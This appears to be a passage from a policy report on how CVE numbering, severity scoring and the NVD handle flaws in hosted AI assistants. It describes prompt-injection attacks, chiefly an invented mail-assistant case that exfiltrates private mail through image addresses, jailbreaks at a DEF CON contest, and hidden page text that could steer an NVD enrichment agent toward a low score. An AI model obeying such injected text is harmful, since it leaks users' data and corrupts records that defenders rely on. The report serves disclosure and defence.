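Google's reason is strongest when the result is a misleading summary, which works only if someone believes it. It is weaker when the hidden text leads an assistant to use a tool, because the user may never see the text or make a decision. Microsoft did fix the 2024 Copilot flaw in which invisible characters carried private data out through a link. The technique was similar, but the researcher there could show what the attacker obtained.

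The refused report may still describe a vulnerability under the CVE rules. If hidden text changes a summary of someone's calendar, a CNA could treat that as a loss of integrity or as only a manipulated answer. EchoLeak's scorers disagreed on the same question.

### What a researcher can do after a refusal

A vendor's right of first refusal is weaker than it sounds. The outcome of a refusal depends on whether the flaw is public and why the vendor refused.

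Under rule 4.2.1.2, the question of a public flaw goes to a Root if the vendor refuses to assign an ID, does not respond within 72 hours, or has documented in advance that it will not assign one. A policy that excludes all server-side flaws would meet the last condition, so the researcher would not have to wait for a reply. Whether OpenAI's policy meets it is less clear, because the policy says "generally". If the Root decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to direct another CNA to assign the ID. That CNA may be a CNA of last resort, a body such as MITRE that handles cases no other CNA covers.

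If the flaw is not yet public, rule 4.2.1.3 distinguishes between two kinds of refusal:

- If the vendor decides that no vulnerability exists, the researcher must use the dispute process.
- If the vendor accepts the vulnerability but chooses not to number it, a researcher who is also a CNA with suitable scope may assign the ID or ask a CNA of last resort to do so.

The wording of the second option is unclear about whether a researcher who is not a CNA can use it. Either way, the researcher needs to know exactly what the vendor decided, because a vendor that says "We fixed this, but we don't number server-side issues" accepts that there was a flaw, while one that says "This is expected behaviour" denies it, which leads to a dispute.

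A researcher can use the first route by publishing the flaw, but this can expose users if the flaw still works. OpenAI asks researchers to keep reports confidential until it has a fix or an adequate workaround. However, under CVE rule 3.2.4.2, a CNA effectively gives up its right of first refusal if the only way to request an ID comes with terms that restrict assigning or publishing it. A bounty portal with strict secrecy terms could have that effect if the vendor offered no other way to request an ID.

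### A disagreement between two CNAs

The CVE Program's minutes for 7 January 2026 describe one dispute. A vendor that was a CNA received a researcher's report and at first did not regard the issue as a vulnerability. A second CNA opened a dispute on the researcher's behalf with MITRE, which was acting as a top-level Root. MITRE put the two CNAs in touch, and they initially disagreed about whether a vulnerability existed. The second CNA eventually published the CVE record.

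The minutes omit the names of the companies and the product, and there is no indication that the case involved AI. But it shows that a vendor's initial refusal can be overcome under the existing rules. However, another CNA had to pursue the case, and most researchers do not have a CNA working for them.

Board members agreed that some decisions are ambiguous, especially when the guidance does not cover the situation, and that researchers often cannot see how a vendor reached its answer. They also clarified that the 72-hour limit is meant to start once someone has decided that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives. The current version of Rule 4.2.1.2 omits that starting point, so a researcher reading it could reasonably expect a quicker answer. Participants also wanted better tools for tracking disputes, because the process relied heavily on email between several organisations.

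### The pilot for AI laboratories

AI companies now find many vulnerabilities in other people's software. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public tally listed 5,087 findings reported to open-source maintainers. The maintainers had patched 629 of them, and 733 advisories had a CVE ID or a GitHub advisory ID. These figures do not measure flaws in Claude.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets terms for laboratories that want to assign IDs to vulnerabilities they discover. It runs for six months, followed by a review. A participating laboratory must supply reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and give a complete weakness classification. It must not assign an ID for a product whose vendor is a listed CNA. If the vendor is not a CNA, the laboratory must say that the vendor can choose another CNA, and it may assign the ID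 itself after 72 hours if nobody else has.

The pilot's scope is unclear. According to one sentence, it should focus research on widely used "frontier labs' products and applications", which, read literally, means ChatGPT, Claude and similar products. But nearly all the operating requirements concern how a laboratory should deal with another company whose product is vulnerable, which suggests the pilot is meant to cover other companies' products.

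The pilot is therefore better understood as covering flaws that laboratories find in outside software. A laboratory that wants to assign CVE IDs to flaws in its own assistant can do so as an ordinary vendor CNA, as OpenAI does, but the pilot does not require it to assign more of them. The pilot would also be awkward to use for a hosted assistant, because the laboratory has to identify the product by its code repository or a download, and a service that runs only on a company's servers may have neither.

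### Is a record of a server-side fix worth having?

The vendors' main argument is that a CVE ID means customers need to act. Security teams often treat each new record as a task, but they have nothing to install if the flaw no longer exists. Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that some customers do not want to spend time on such records. The burden could grow, because AI tools are finding flaws faster. Microsoft (2026) expects larger monthly releases to become normal, although it has not changed its criteria for which flaws need a fix.

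Microsoft also showed that vendors can reduce this burden. It added a column to its security guide that shows whether customers need to act, provided matching information for automated tools, and uses the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag in the CVE Record. Teams can use this information to filter out completed cloud fixes, but they have no equivalent way to find records that a vendor never published.

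Defenders want these records because a fix stops future attacks without undoing earlier ones. In May 2026 Microsoft published eight CVEs for flaws it had already fixed in its cloud services. Security Point Break (2026) argued that they mattered because customers had no action to take: "Microsoft patched the problem. You own the exposure." No one had reported an attack using any of the eight, but a customer might still want to check its logs, since the vendor does not know which of the exposed files were sensitive or whom the customer would have to notify.

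The CVE rules support the defenders here. Rule 4.2.2.2 recommends disclosing a flaw and assigning it a CVE ID if it could cause significant harm, or if people outside the vendor need to act *or assess the risk*. When Microsoft changed its policy, it pointed out that either condition is enough and urged other CNAs to consider how the rule applied to their products. A prompt injection that could have copied a company's mail for several months would usually meet both, even if the vendor fixed it before the company heard about it.

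Public details can also help developers of other products. Google Cloud fixed previously unknown flaws in Vertex AI, its platform for building AI applications, and then published its researchers' work on them. A blog post can provide much of this help without a CVE ID, and it may explain the flaw far better than a one-sentence record. But a company that uses products from fifty vendors cannot easily follow fifty blogs, and without a common identifier it may not realise that two posts describe the same flaw.

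## What would vendors have to publish for a score that others can check?

A common identifier helps people find a flaw, but they can't check its severity score without the facts behind the ratings. Microsoft's and the NVD's scores for EchoLeak differ by 1.8 points, and Microsoft's one-sentence description does little to help anyone else choose between them.

Microsoft has most of the facts behind the disputed ratings. If a vendor published such facts, scorers might still disagree, but they could say which rating they disagree on and why.

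### What a second scorer needs

The list below comes from the disputes about EchoLeak and similar flaws. The last column shows where the CVE Program's rules place each kind of information. The rules also let CNAs use optional parts of the record format.

| What to publish | What it helps settle | Its place under the CVE rules |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy: whose instructions the product obeys and what data may leave | Whether the flaw is a vulnerability, and whether an altered answer is a loss of integrity | None specified |
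| Component at fault | The CWE entry, and scope in CVSS 3.1 or the vulnerable system in 4.0 | Affected product details (5.1.2) and weakness type (5.1.7) |
| Application and model builds, or dates | Who was exposed, and which build the score describes | Affected product details, with no rule for a model inside another company's product |
| Default permissions and connected tools | Confidentiality, integrity and availability, and whether the default itself is insecure (4.1.3) | None specified |
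| What the user has to do | User interaction | None specified for the action itself, although a CVSS vector gives the rating |
| Number of attempts and successes | Attack complexity, and attack requirements in CVSS 4.0 | None specified |
| What the fix changed | Whether a later report describes a new flaw or an incomplete fix (4.2.8) | Fixed versions (5.1.5), but not the nature of the change |

Vendors can put the items with no set place in the prose description or a linked advisory, but software can't easily use them there, as the ChatGPT record showed. According to the CVE rules, the prose description is becoming less important as automation improves.

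Vendors also want people who report flaws to give better information about versions. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that a model's name is not enough to fix a flaw, because people can use the same model through a website, an API or another company's product. They also need the model's version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location. Most of the 12 systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

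Even exact model names may not be enough. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened for harmful requests. While judging the entries, the organisers discovered that they had connected the two models in an unexpectedly permissive way. When WildGuard detected a problem, the system asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal itself. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants could not see the setting. A record that listed only "OLMo with WildGuard" would not have distinguished this system from a safer one built from the same two models.

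### An invented record for a mail assistant

The product, dates and test results in this example are invented. The CVE rules reserve IDs that begin with "CVE-1900-" for examples, so the ID can't refer to a real flaw. The example shows what a complete public account could contain, but it doesn't follow the technical format of a CVE Record.

| Part of the account | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| ID | CVE-1900-10001 |
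| Product | Example Mail Assistant, a web service, from 3 March to 19 May 2026. Tag: exclusively-hosted-service |
| Model | Example-LM, release 4, for the whole period |
| Description | A stranger's email could make the assistant put text from the user's other messages in an image address. The chat window then requested the image, which sent the text to the stranger's server |
| Components at fault | The prompt builder, which combined strangers' mail with private mail, and the chat window, which loaded images from any address |
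| Weaknesses | CWE-349 and CWE-1426 |
| Security policy | The assistant takes instructions only from the signed-in user. Incoming mail must not change what it reports about other messages. No mail content leaves the account without the user's approval |
| Default access | The assistant can read the whole mailbox. It cannot send mail or open other files |
| User action | The user asks for a summary of the inbox |
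| Tests before the fix | 41 leaks in 200 attempts on 14 May, using 20 test mailboxes. A leak means that private text reached the testers' server |
| CVSS 3.1 | 7.1. The attack works over a network with low complexity and no privileges, but the user has to take part. Scope is unchanged. The loss is high for confidentiality, low for integrity and none for availability |
| Fix | On 19 May the chat window stopped loading remote images, and the vendor retrained its injection filter |
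| Tests after the fix | On 20 May, none of 60 ways of writing an image address caused a request. The original email altered 0 of 100 answers, and reworded emails altered 6 of 100 |
| Reference | The vendor's advisory, with the test log |

A second scorer can now trace most of the ratings to a stated fact. User interaction is "required" because the user has to ask for a summary. Confidentiality is "high" because the assistant can read the whole mailbox. Scope is "unchanged" if the assistant and the mailbox share one set of access rules, which the advisory should confirm. The integrity rating is "low" because the policy protects the assistant's reports about other messages. Without that sentence in the policy, a scorer could reasonably choose "none", which would make the score 6.5.

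Scorers could still disagree about the attack complexity rating, because CVSS has no threshold for an attack that works about one time in five. Choosing "high" instead of "low" would reduce the score from 7.1 to 5.9. But anyone comparing the two scores could see that this rating accounted for the whole difference and look up the test results behind it.

CWE-1426 is still a discouraged entry, but naming the components at fault gives developers a better guide to the repair than either CWE number.

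Tests after the fix show that the leak has stopped, but a stranger can still sometimes change a summary, which violates the policy. If the other ratings stayed the same, this remaining flaw would score 4.3. The CNA would then have to decide whether the flaw needs its own ID.

### Why a clean test does not prove a fix

A tester can usually check a conventional fix by running the old attack once and seeing it fail. A single failure means much less if the attack worked only some of the time before the fix. At the 7% success rate used earlier, an attack on an unfixed flaw would still fail twenty times in a row about 23% of the time.

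Each additional failed attempt lowers the upper limit on an attack's success rate, but never to zero. Suppose an attack fails in all of 100 independent attempts. If its true success rate were 3%, the chance of 100 failures would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. A rate of about 3% is therefore the highest still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. After n failures and no successes, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 divided by n. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

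A 3% rate could still matter. If an attacker sent the email to 1,000 people and each of them asked for a summary, the attacker would expect about 30 leaks.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real use. A hundred attempts on one mailbox reveal little about a mailbox with different contents. In the invented record, the testers made ten attempts on each of 20 mailboxes. If results vary a lot between mailboxes, those 200 attempts provide less information than one attempt on each of 200 mailboxes would.

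The larger problem is that the limit applies only to the attack the testers tried. An attacker whose email no longer works will write another. A vendor should therefore report separate results for the original email and for new ones written after the fix, as the invented record does. The result for the new emails still depends on how skilled the testers were and how long they tried.

The vendor can check the rendering fix much more directly. A tester gives the chat window fixed text containing an image address and watches whether the browser requests the image. This test doesn't involve the model, so the same text should produce the same result every time. The tester can list the ways of writing an image or link and the servers that the page may contact, and work through them. The list might be incomplete, as the filter and approved domains in EchoLeak were, but another tester can read it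 and add what is missing.

Either kind of fix can stop working after an update. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) recommends that vendors keep the examples from each accepted report and rerun them periodically, because a problem solved in one version of a model can return in a later one.

### Proposals for wider flaw reports

Rerunning old examples is part of Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a process proposed by Cattell and colleagues that would cover biased or otherwise faulty output as well as security problems. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the vendor has set for the model. The vendor would publish that intent and scope in an extended model card, a document that describes a model and its uses. The card would cover the whole system, including its filters, and where possible would include measurable targets,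 such as a malware detector's false-alarm rate.

Someone who found a flaw would send the vendor a report with this information:

- the vendor, the system and the reporter
- a description of the flaw, and whether it lies in the model's design or the surrounding software
- whether it is a one-off error or a systematic one
- the part of the model card that the behaviour violates
- sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced

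The vendor would check whether the samples support the report and whether the behaviour violates the card. It could reject a report on statistical grounds, for example if the reporter had picked out the few failures from many normal answers. The reporter could then appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the vendor's confidential data. Accepted flaws would go into Common Flaws and Exposures, a new catalogue modelled on CVE.

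A published card would supply the security policy that CVE Records lack. But a vendor could avoid reports by writing a vague card or excluding most problems from its scope. Cattell and colleagues recognise that some cards, such as the one for Mistral's base model, are too sparse for their process. As a partial remedy, they would bring a use into scope once enough people rely on it, even if the vendor never listed it.

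The DEF CON contest in August 2024 tested this process. According to McGregor and colleagues, 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The judges returned most reports at the first stage, often because the report showed one bad answer rather than a systematic failure. They introduced $50 prizes for interesting single examples and kept $500 prizes for systematic failures. So many people then submitted individual jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them after the first day.

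The contest software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts. A similar log would make a published success rate more credible. But requiring systematic evidence makes more sense for a claim about a model's general behaviour than for a claim of data theft. If an assistant leaks one private message to a stranger, it has violated its security policy, even if the next hundred attempts fail. Those attempts still matter for scoring the flaw and testing the fix.

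*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) makes a related proposal but puts more emphasis on getting each report to everyone affected. Two of its authors, Longpre and Appel, describe a standard report in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). It would identify the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, list the policies the flaw violates and add tags to help set priorities. For flaws in a model's output, they recommend reporting how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. That would give CVSS scorers the count of attempts and successes they lack.

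The reports would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass them to the affected model developers, application makers, hosting services and government agencies, and later to the public. Under the proposal, vendors would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also recommends standard templates and a coordination centre, where an organisation could subscribe to reports about a particular model.

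### From proposal to working tool

FLARE-AI, the tool that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, puts part of the 2025 proposal into practice. Anyone can use it to write a report and choose who receives it. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Optional entries include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical test results and a session identifier that helps the vendor find the relevant logs. The tool produces a report that software can read and convert for use in the CVE system.

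The conversion would settle only some disputes about scores. The CVE-compatible fields that Longpre and colleagues list include user interaction and the three kinds of impact, but not attack complexity or scope. Their example report describes the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon", with no count of attempts. It names GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but its description gives results for two other OpenAI models. The reporter also has to infer the policy that the attack violated, an "implicit expectation" that details of the model remain private, and a better form wouldn't change that if the vendor has never stated the policy.

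Adoption is at an early stage. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the tool's release on 1 July 2026. At that point it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to measure whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps vendors and researchers handle vulnerabilities that affect several companies. CERT/CC can then contact the vendors and issue CVE IDs, although a vendor that is a CNA has the right of first refusal to issue them.

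### Costs and objections

Attackers could use much of this information. They could judge from a success rate whether an attack was worth trying, and see from a list of connected tools what they could reach. Longpre and Appel point out that early disclosure is riskier when a flaw affects several products, because some vendors may not have fixed it yet. Longpre and colleagues add that a central collection of unpatched flaws would itself be a target. FLARE-AI does not store reports on its server by default.

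However, the vendor can leave out the exact wording of a malicious email, because the score does not depend on it, and can wait until the fix is in place before publishing the rest. The CVE rules also let CNAs share extra details under restricted access, as long as the basic information is public. Outsiders could then recalculate the score, but they would have to trust the test results unless an organization such as CERT/CC repeated the tests.

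Another difficulty is that hosted products change often. Cattell and colleagues note that a model's behaviour can change from day to day and that users can't reproduce a problem after the vendor fixes it. A vendor can't sensibly publish a new success rate every day, but a dated measurement is enough to support a score for the product on that date. The CVE rules recommend updating a record when important information changes, and they let the CNA consider the cost. To let others confirm the original result, the vendor also has to keep the old build or a detailed log.

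The objection that vendors gain little is harder to answer. A company that publishes "41 leaks in 200 attempts" may look worse than a competitor that publishes one vague sentence, and a clear security policy makes violations easier to prove. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers make reports public or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that a vendor may reject a report and quietly fix the problem. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Longpre recalls that software companies once didn't want to hear about security bugs either. But McGregor and colleagues say that hackers and software companies took decades to develop a productive relationship.

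Some items on the list also take more work than others. Repeated tests take staff time, and someone has to judge the results. But the vendor already knows which component it changed, what the user had to do and which tools the product could use by default. For EchoLeak, Microsoft could have settled the argument about user interaction, and probably the one about scope, by publishing those facts, with no further tests.

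## What can the NVD add, and what would it have to change?

Publishing the facts behind a score helps only if someone outside the vendor checks the ratings against them. The NVD's analysts used to do this routinely by rating CVEs themselves, even when the vendor had already supplied a score, which is why EchoLeak has two scores. NIST ended that practice in April 2026, so for many new AI flaws the vendor's score may be the only one.

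### Which flaws the NVD enriches first

NIST (2026) announced the change in *NIST Updates NVD Operations to Address Record CVE Growth*. Since 15 April, NVD staff have given priority to three groups of CVEs:

- flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, which staff aim to enrich within one business day of listing
- flaws in software used within the federal government
- flaws in "critical software", as defined by Executive Order 14028, a 2021 presidential order on cybersecurity

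Critical software includes products with components that run with elevated privileges, control access to data, or have privileged access outside normal trust boundaries.

Every other CVE still appears in the NVD, but is labelled as lowest priority and not scheduled for immediate enrichment. NIST also moved its backlog of CVEs from before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category. The label doesn't mean that an analyst has examined the flaw and found it minor. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment, which staff will schedule as resources allow.

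The reason for the change is the growth in CVE submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the backlog began when a contract for analysts lapsed in February 2024. The backlog grew from about 13,000 CVEs in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

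The NVD has 21 analysts, according to Just Security. If that many worked through 2025, each enriched about 2,000 CVEs, or eight per working day. That leaves at most an hour per CVE, which is very little time to analyze an attack like EchoLeak that passes through several components.

### What happens to a prompt-injection record

The table applies NIST's policy to four kinds of record. It includes CISA because the agency's own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, supplies scores when CNAs leave them out.

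| Record | What NVD staff normally add | Score a reader is likely to see |
|---|---|---|
| In a priority group, with a vendor's score | Weakness type and product identifiers | The vendor's |
| In a priority group, with no vendor's score | Weakness type, product identifiers and, if CISA hasn't scored it, a score | CISA's or the NVD's |
| Outside the priority groups, with a vendor's score | Nothing, unless someone asks | The vendor's |
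| Outside the priority groups, with no vendor's score | Nothing, unless someone asks | CISA's, or none |

Researchers often report prompt injections privately, and vendors fix many of them before publishing a record, so few are likely to enter the catalogue of exploited flaws. Some AI products should qualify through the other two groups. An assistant that can open a whole company's mail and files arguably counts as critical software, because it has privileged access to data and reads text from strangers. A small developer's chat plugin might not count, even if an injection could empty its user's mailbox.

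If Microsoft had published the EchoLeak record after the change, readers would probably have seen only the 9.3. The one exception, according to the NVD's description of its process, is that an analyst already working on a record may add a second score if the existing one isn't supported by the CVSS guidelines or public information. This could cover many AI flaws with descriptions as brief as EchoLeak's, but the analyst has to notice the problem and can still choose not to add a score.

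Late additions to a record may also go unnoticed. NIST used to reanalyse every modified CVE that it had enriched, but now does so only if it knows of a change that materially affects the enrichment. A vendor that later adds a test result or explains what the user had to do may therefore have to email NIST to get the record reanalysed.

NVD analysts choose a record's weakness type from a subset of CWE called the CWE-1003 view, which the NVD developed with MITRE. They can assign CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, only if the subset includes it. If the AI entries are missing, adding them would be one of the easiest improvements.

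### Bugs that AI finds and flaws in AI products

Flaws in AI products did not overwhelm the NVD. SC Media (2026) reports more than 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 as of 18 September and a forecast of about 96,000 for the full year. At Maugeri's 0.52% share, adversarial AI flaws would make up only about 500 of those 96,000. The share may have risen since his study, but even a tenfold increase would bring it to only about 5% of the total.

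Much of the recent growth comes from people using AI to find mistakes in ordinary software. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* describes CVE-2026-123007, a bug in the web server NGINX that had gone unnoticed since 2015 until an AI tool found it. The cause was an integer underflow, in which a calculation produces a number below the minimum its storage can hold. In another project, a Microsoft researcher and an intern spent three months using an AI tool to examine parts of the Linux kernel. They reported 59 bugs, which were over eight years old on average and led to 33 CVEs.

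These are the ordinary bugs that the CVE system handles well. But AI-assisted discovery can't explain the whole increase, since most of the 263% rise came before the models that SC Media says are accelerating it.

AI flaws and bugs in ordinary software compete for the same NVD analysts. A widely used web server probably meets the definition of critical software, so a memory bug in it moves ahead of a prompt injection in a little-known AI product. When both qualify for priority, the memory bug is likely to take less time to enrich because its weakness type and affected versions are clearer. If the NVD matched its record 2025 output, it would enrich about 44% of the CVEs forecast for 2026. More bugs in ordinary software therefore leave less time for AI flaws, even if their number stays the same.

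### How much was the second score worth?

The Office of Inspector General recommended that NIST spend less effort on scoring, and estimated that this would free about $800,000 over two years. NIST had been skipping vulnerabilities that others had already scored since June 2025, but the office found duplicate scoring as late as that December.

The recommendation is based partly on an experiment in which three cybersecurity specialists in the Inspector General's office used CVSS 3.1 to score a random sample of 72 vulnerabilities, with two specialists rating each one. The two raters produced the same vector for only 8 of the 69 vulnerabilities they completed (12%). A test with an AI model gave similarly inconsistent results.

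That figure sounds worse than it is, because a vector has eight ratings and one difference breaks a match. If two scorers agreed on each rating 77% of the time, independently of the others, they would agree on all eight about 12% of the time. By that standard, the dispute between Microsoft and the NVD over two of EchoLeak's ratings looks fairly normal. Some of the mismatched vectors may also have produced similar scores. NIST objected that its analysts receive several months of training and that a colleague checks every score.

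NIST also argued that vendors may be biased when they score their own products, and that independent scores guard against this. The Inspector General replied that NIST had provided no evidence of bias. Vendors have an advantage over NVD analysts because they can use unpublished information. For an AI product, this may include the model's instructions and the logs of the attack.

Because scoring is inconsistent, a second score is weak grounds for correcting the first. But removing the second score doesn't make the first more reliable, and readers who see only one score can't tell from it that the ratings were debatable. EchoLeak's second score was useful mainly because it showed which two ratings were in dispute. NIST could keep this benefit and save most of the effort by adding second scores only to records in which a single uncertain rating changes the severity band.

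### Names for hosted assistants and models

The NVD's main unique contribution is product identifiers. Its analysts spend most of their time on CPE applicability statements, which are machine-readable records of the versions and configurations a flaw affects. CISA also wrote these statements until December 2024, when it stopped, partly because the work took so long. The NVD is now the only US government source. NIST maintains the dictionary of approved names and receives proposed additions by email, which analysts process by hand. It is developing a console so that vendors can submit entries in the right format.

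An NVD applicability statement can already specify that an application is vulnerable only when it runs on a particular operating system. NIST could treat an AI product's model in much the same way, so that a statement covers version 3.2 of an application only when it uses release 4 of a named model. Customers who had switched to another model could then see that the vulnerability might not affect them.

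For an exclusively hosted service, the statement would need start and end dates, both marked as dates. The NVD's entry for ChatGPT has only an end date, and it isn't marked as a date. A scanner would still have nothing to inspect, but a company could check whether its staff used the service between those dates.

Creating a dictionary entry for every unannounced model update would take a lot of work. NIST could reduce it by listing only the releases that vendors name publicly and identifying other updates by date. Either way, an analyst can't identify a model that the vendor hasn't disclosed.

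Package URLs (PURLs), which CVE Records now accept, offer another way to name some AI products. A PURL identifies software by its place in a package manager, a service that developers use to install code libraries. Energy Central notes that PURLs currently work only for open-source software distributed this way. They could name an open-source toolkit for building agents, but a commercial assistant still needs a CPE name.

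NIST could make these changes in its current revision of the CPE specification. So far it has focused on hardware. At a workshop in June, NIST (2026) held sessions on problems with CPE, directions for version 3, and how to score hardware flaws, but none on AI products. NIST also wants the revision to reflect more than a decade of experience with CPE, so it could cover hosted services.

In the meantime, the NVD may show the vendor's description of affected products. A machine-generated briefing, Tech Jacks Solutions' *NIST National Vulnerability Database (NVD) Expands to Include SSVC and "Affected" Information* (2026), reports that NIST planned to add this information on 17 June. If the NVD does show it, a CNA that recorded the model and the dates in its CVE Record could get them to NVD users without waiting for an analyst.

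### Guidance, reasons and success rates

The NVD now scores fewer flaws, but its analysts' experience could still help the CNAs that do the scoring. NIST trains its analysts and checks their work, so they must have some shared view of how to handle difficult ratings. NIST could publish that view as worked examples for AI products. Useful cases would include an assistant that reads a stranger's email only after its user asks a question, an agent that uses its owner's account at a stranger's request, and an answer that an attacker has changed without touching any stored file. Each example should give the rating, the reason for it, and the fact that would change the rating.

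CNAs could ignore the examples, because FIRST owns CVSS and NIST can only explain how it interprets the method. But a vendor whose scoring departed from the examples would at least have a specific difference to justify. The hardware scoring session in June suggests that NIST is willing to consider how CVSS applies to one type of product.

NIST has already built part of what it would need to show competing scores. Since 2024 the NVD has displayed scores and weakness types from CNAs and CISA beside its own and named the organisation that supplied each one, according to the updates on NIST's *National Vulnerability Database* page. It doesn't show the reasoning behind them. One sentence from each scorer on each disputed rating would be enough. For scope, one scorer might write that the assistant and the mailbox share one set of access rules, and the other that they do not.

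Success rates are harder to add. CVSS has no field for them, and NVD systems import only certain kinds of data from CVE Records, such as references, weakness types and scores. NIST could display the number of attempts and successes beside the vector, with the test date and the model used, without changing the score. But the CVE Program would first have to give CNAs a standard field for this data. Otherwise analysts would have to search advisories and copy the numbers by hand.

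### What the NVD cannot do

NVD staff can only enrich a vulnerability that already has a CVE ID. ForcedLeak and GeminiJack, which both exposed company data through AI assistants, appear to have none. Even an unlimited budget for NVD analysts would not bring them into the database, because CNAs and Roots decide whether to assign IDs.

An analyst also can't test a hosted assistant after the vendor has changed it. By the time a record appears, the vulnerable version may no longer exist outside the vendor's systems. Emailing NIST for a second score doesn't help, because the person who answers will have the same one-sentence description as everyone else.

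Another organisation could do the testing earlier. The CVE Program allows Authorized Data Publishers to add information to other organisations' records, and CISA publishes its Vulnrichment data as one of them. In 2025, CISA set out plans to expand the arrangement. A laboratory with experience of attacking AI systems could become a publisher, test a flaw before the vendor fixes it, and add its ratings under its own name. This would require the vendor's cooperation and permission to test a live service, so it would suit coordinated disclosures better than flaws that become public without warning.

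### NIST's request for information

On 12 August 2026 NIST asked the public how it should modernise the NVD for an age of AI. Comments closed on 13 October. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* lists seven subjects, including risk assessment, data standards and the future purpose of the database. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), NIST asks in some questions whether current identifiers, product names and scoring systems are adequate for an AI-driven environment. Respondents could use those questions to raise hosted assistants and attacks that work only some of the time, although NIST mainly describes the problem as how fast AI can find and exploit bugs.

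One question is about how the NVD could connect better with vendor advisories and vulnerability disclosure programmes. This matters for AI flaws because, if a vendor publishes the facts a scorer needs, most of them are likely to be in an advisory. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a blog post from the disclosure project disclose.io, advises respondents to separate requests for NIST from requests for the CVE Program. Poor descriptions, for example, are mostly for CNAs to fix, and NIST can't fix them by changing its database.

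The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, responded jointly with the Software Safety Institute. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes four structural changes to rebuild the CVE ecosystem. It describes the problem as AI-driven threats outpacing traditional vulnerability management. This is again a problem of the volume of bugs and attacks, and a faster system would help AI products only indirectly, by giving analysts more time.

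NIST's most concrete step is to use AI to enrich NVD records. It is developing a tool called V-etalon for this purpose and plans to release it on GitHub. On 17 September it held a webinar about an AI agent that helps with enrichment. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced that the session would cover the agent's design, problems found during development and early results. None of these announcements includes a plan for naming or scoring AI products.

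An enrichment agent would itself be an AI application that reads text from strangers. The disclose.io post warns that attackers can influence CVE descriptions, which makes the agent a target for prompt injection. The references are an even easier route because they can lead to pages that anyone might have written. Hidden text on such a page could tell the agent to rate the flaw as low severity. NIST could limit the agent to returning a valid CVSS vector, but a vector with the wrong ratings is still valid. Scanners and compliance checks would then repeat the error.

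A second experienced team member currently checks each analyst's work before publication. Keeping that step would help, as long as the reviewer reads the source rather than just checking that the answer looks plausible. The post also calls for NIST to publish error rates and label which data a person has reviewed. Both would be especially useful for AI flaws, where sparse descriptions leave the most for an agent to guess.

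### CISA's framework for better records

CISA is trying to improve CVE Records before they reach the NVD. In September 2026 it published a white paper, *The CVE Program: Establishing a Quality Era Framework*, which argues that the programme should shift its focus from growth to quality. SC Media describes the framework's four dimensions as governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. CISA proposes measures for each. Those for content include the percentage of records that meet defined quality criteria and the rate at which CNAs correct or update published records.

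The effect on AI flaws will depend on those criteria. GitLab's record for its prompt injection could pass if they only require completed fields, but it would fail if they require enough information to identify the faulty component or check the score. CISA could ask for that information without writing rules specific to AI, since one-line descriptions of conventional flaws have the same problem.

A high correction rate might mean that a CNA is careless, but a vendor that adds new test results whenever its model changes would also have a high rate. If CISA treated every update as a sign of poor quality, it would discourage vendors of AI products from keeping their records accurate.

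CISA has not set deadlines for any of this. Cian Heasley of the security company Acumen Cyber, quoted in ITPro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), expects little to change in the short term.
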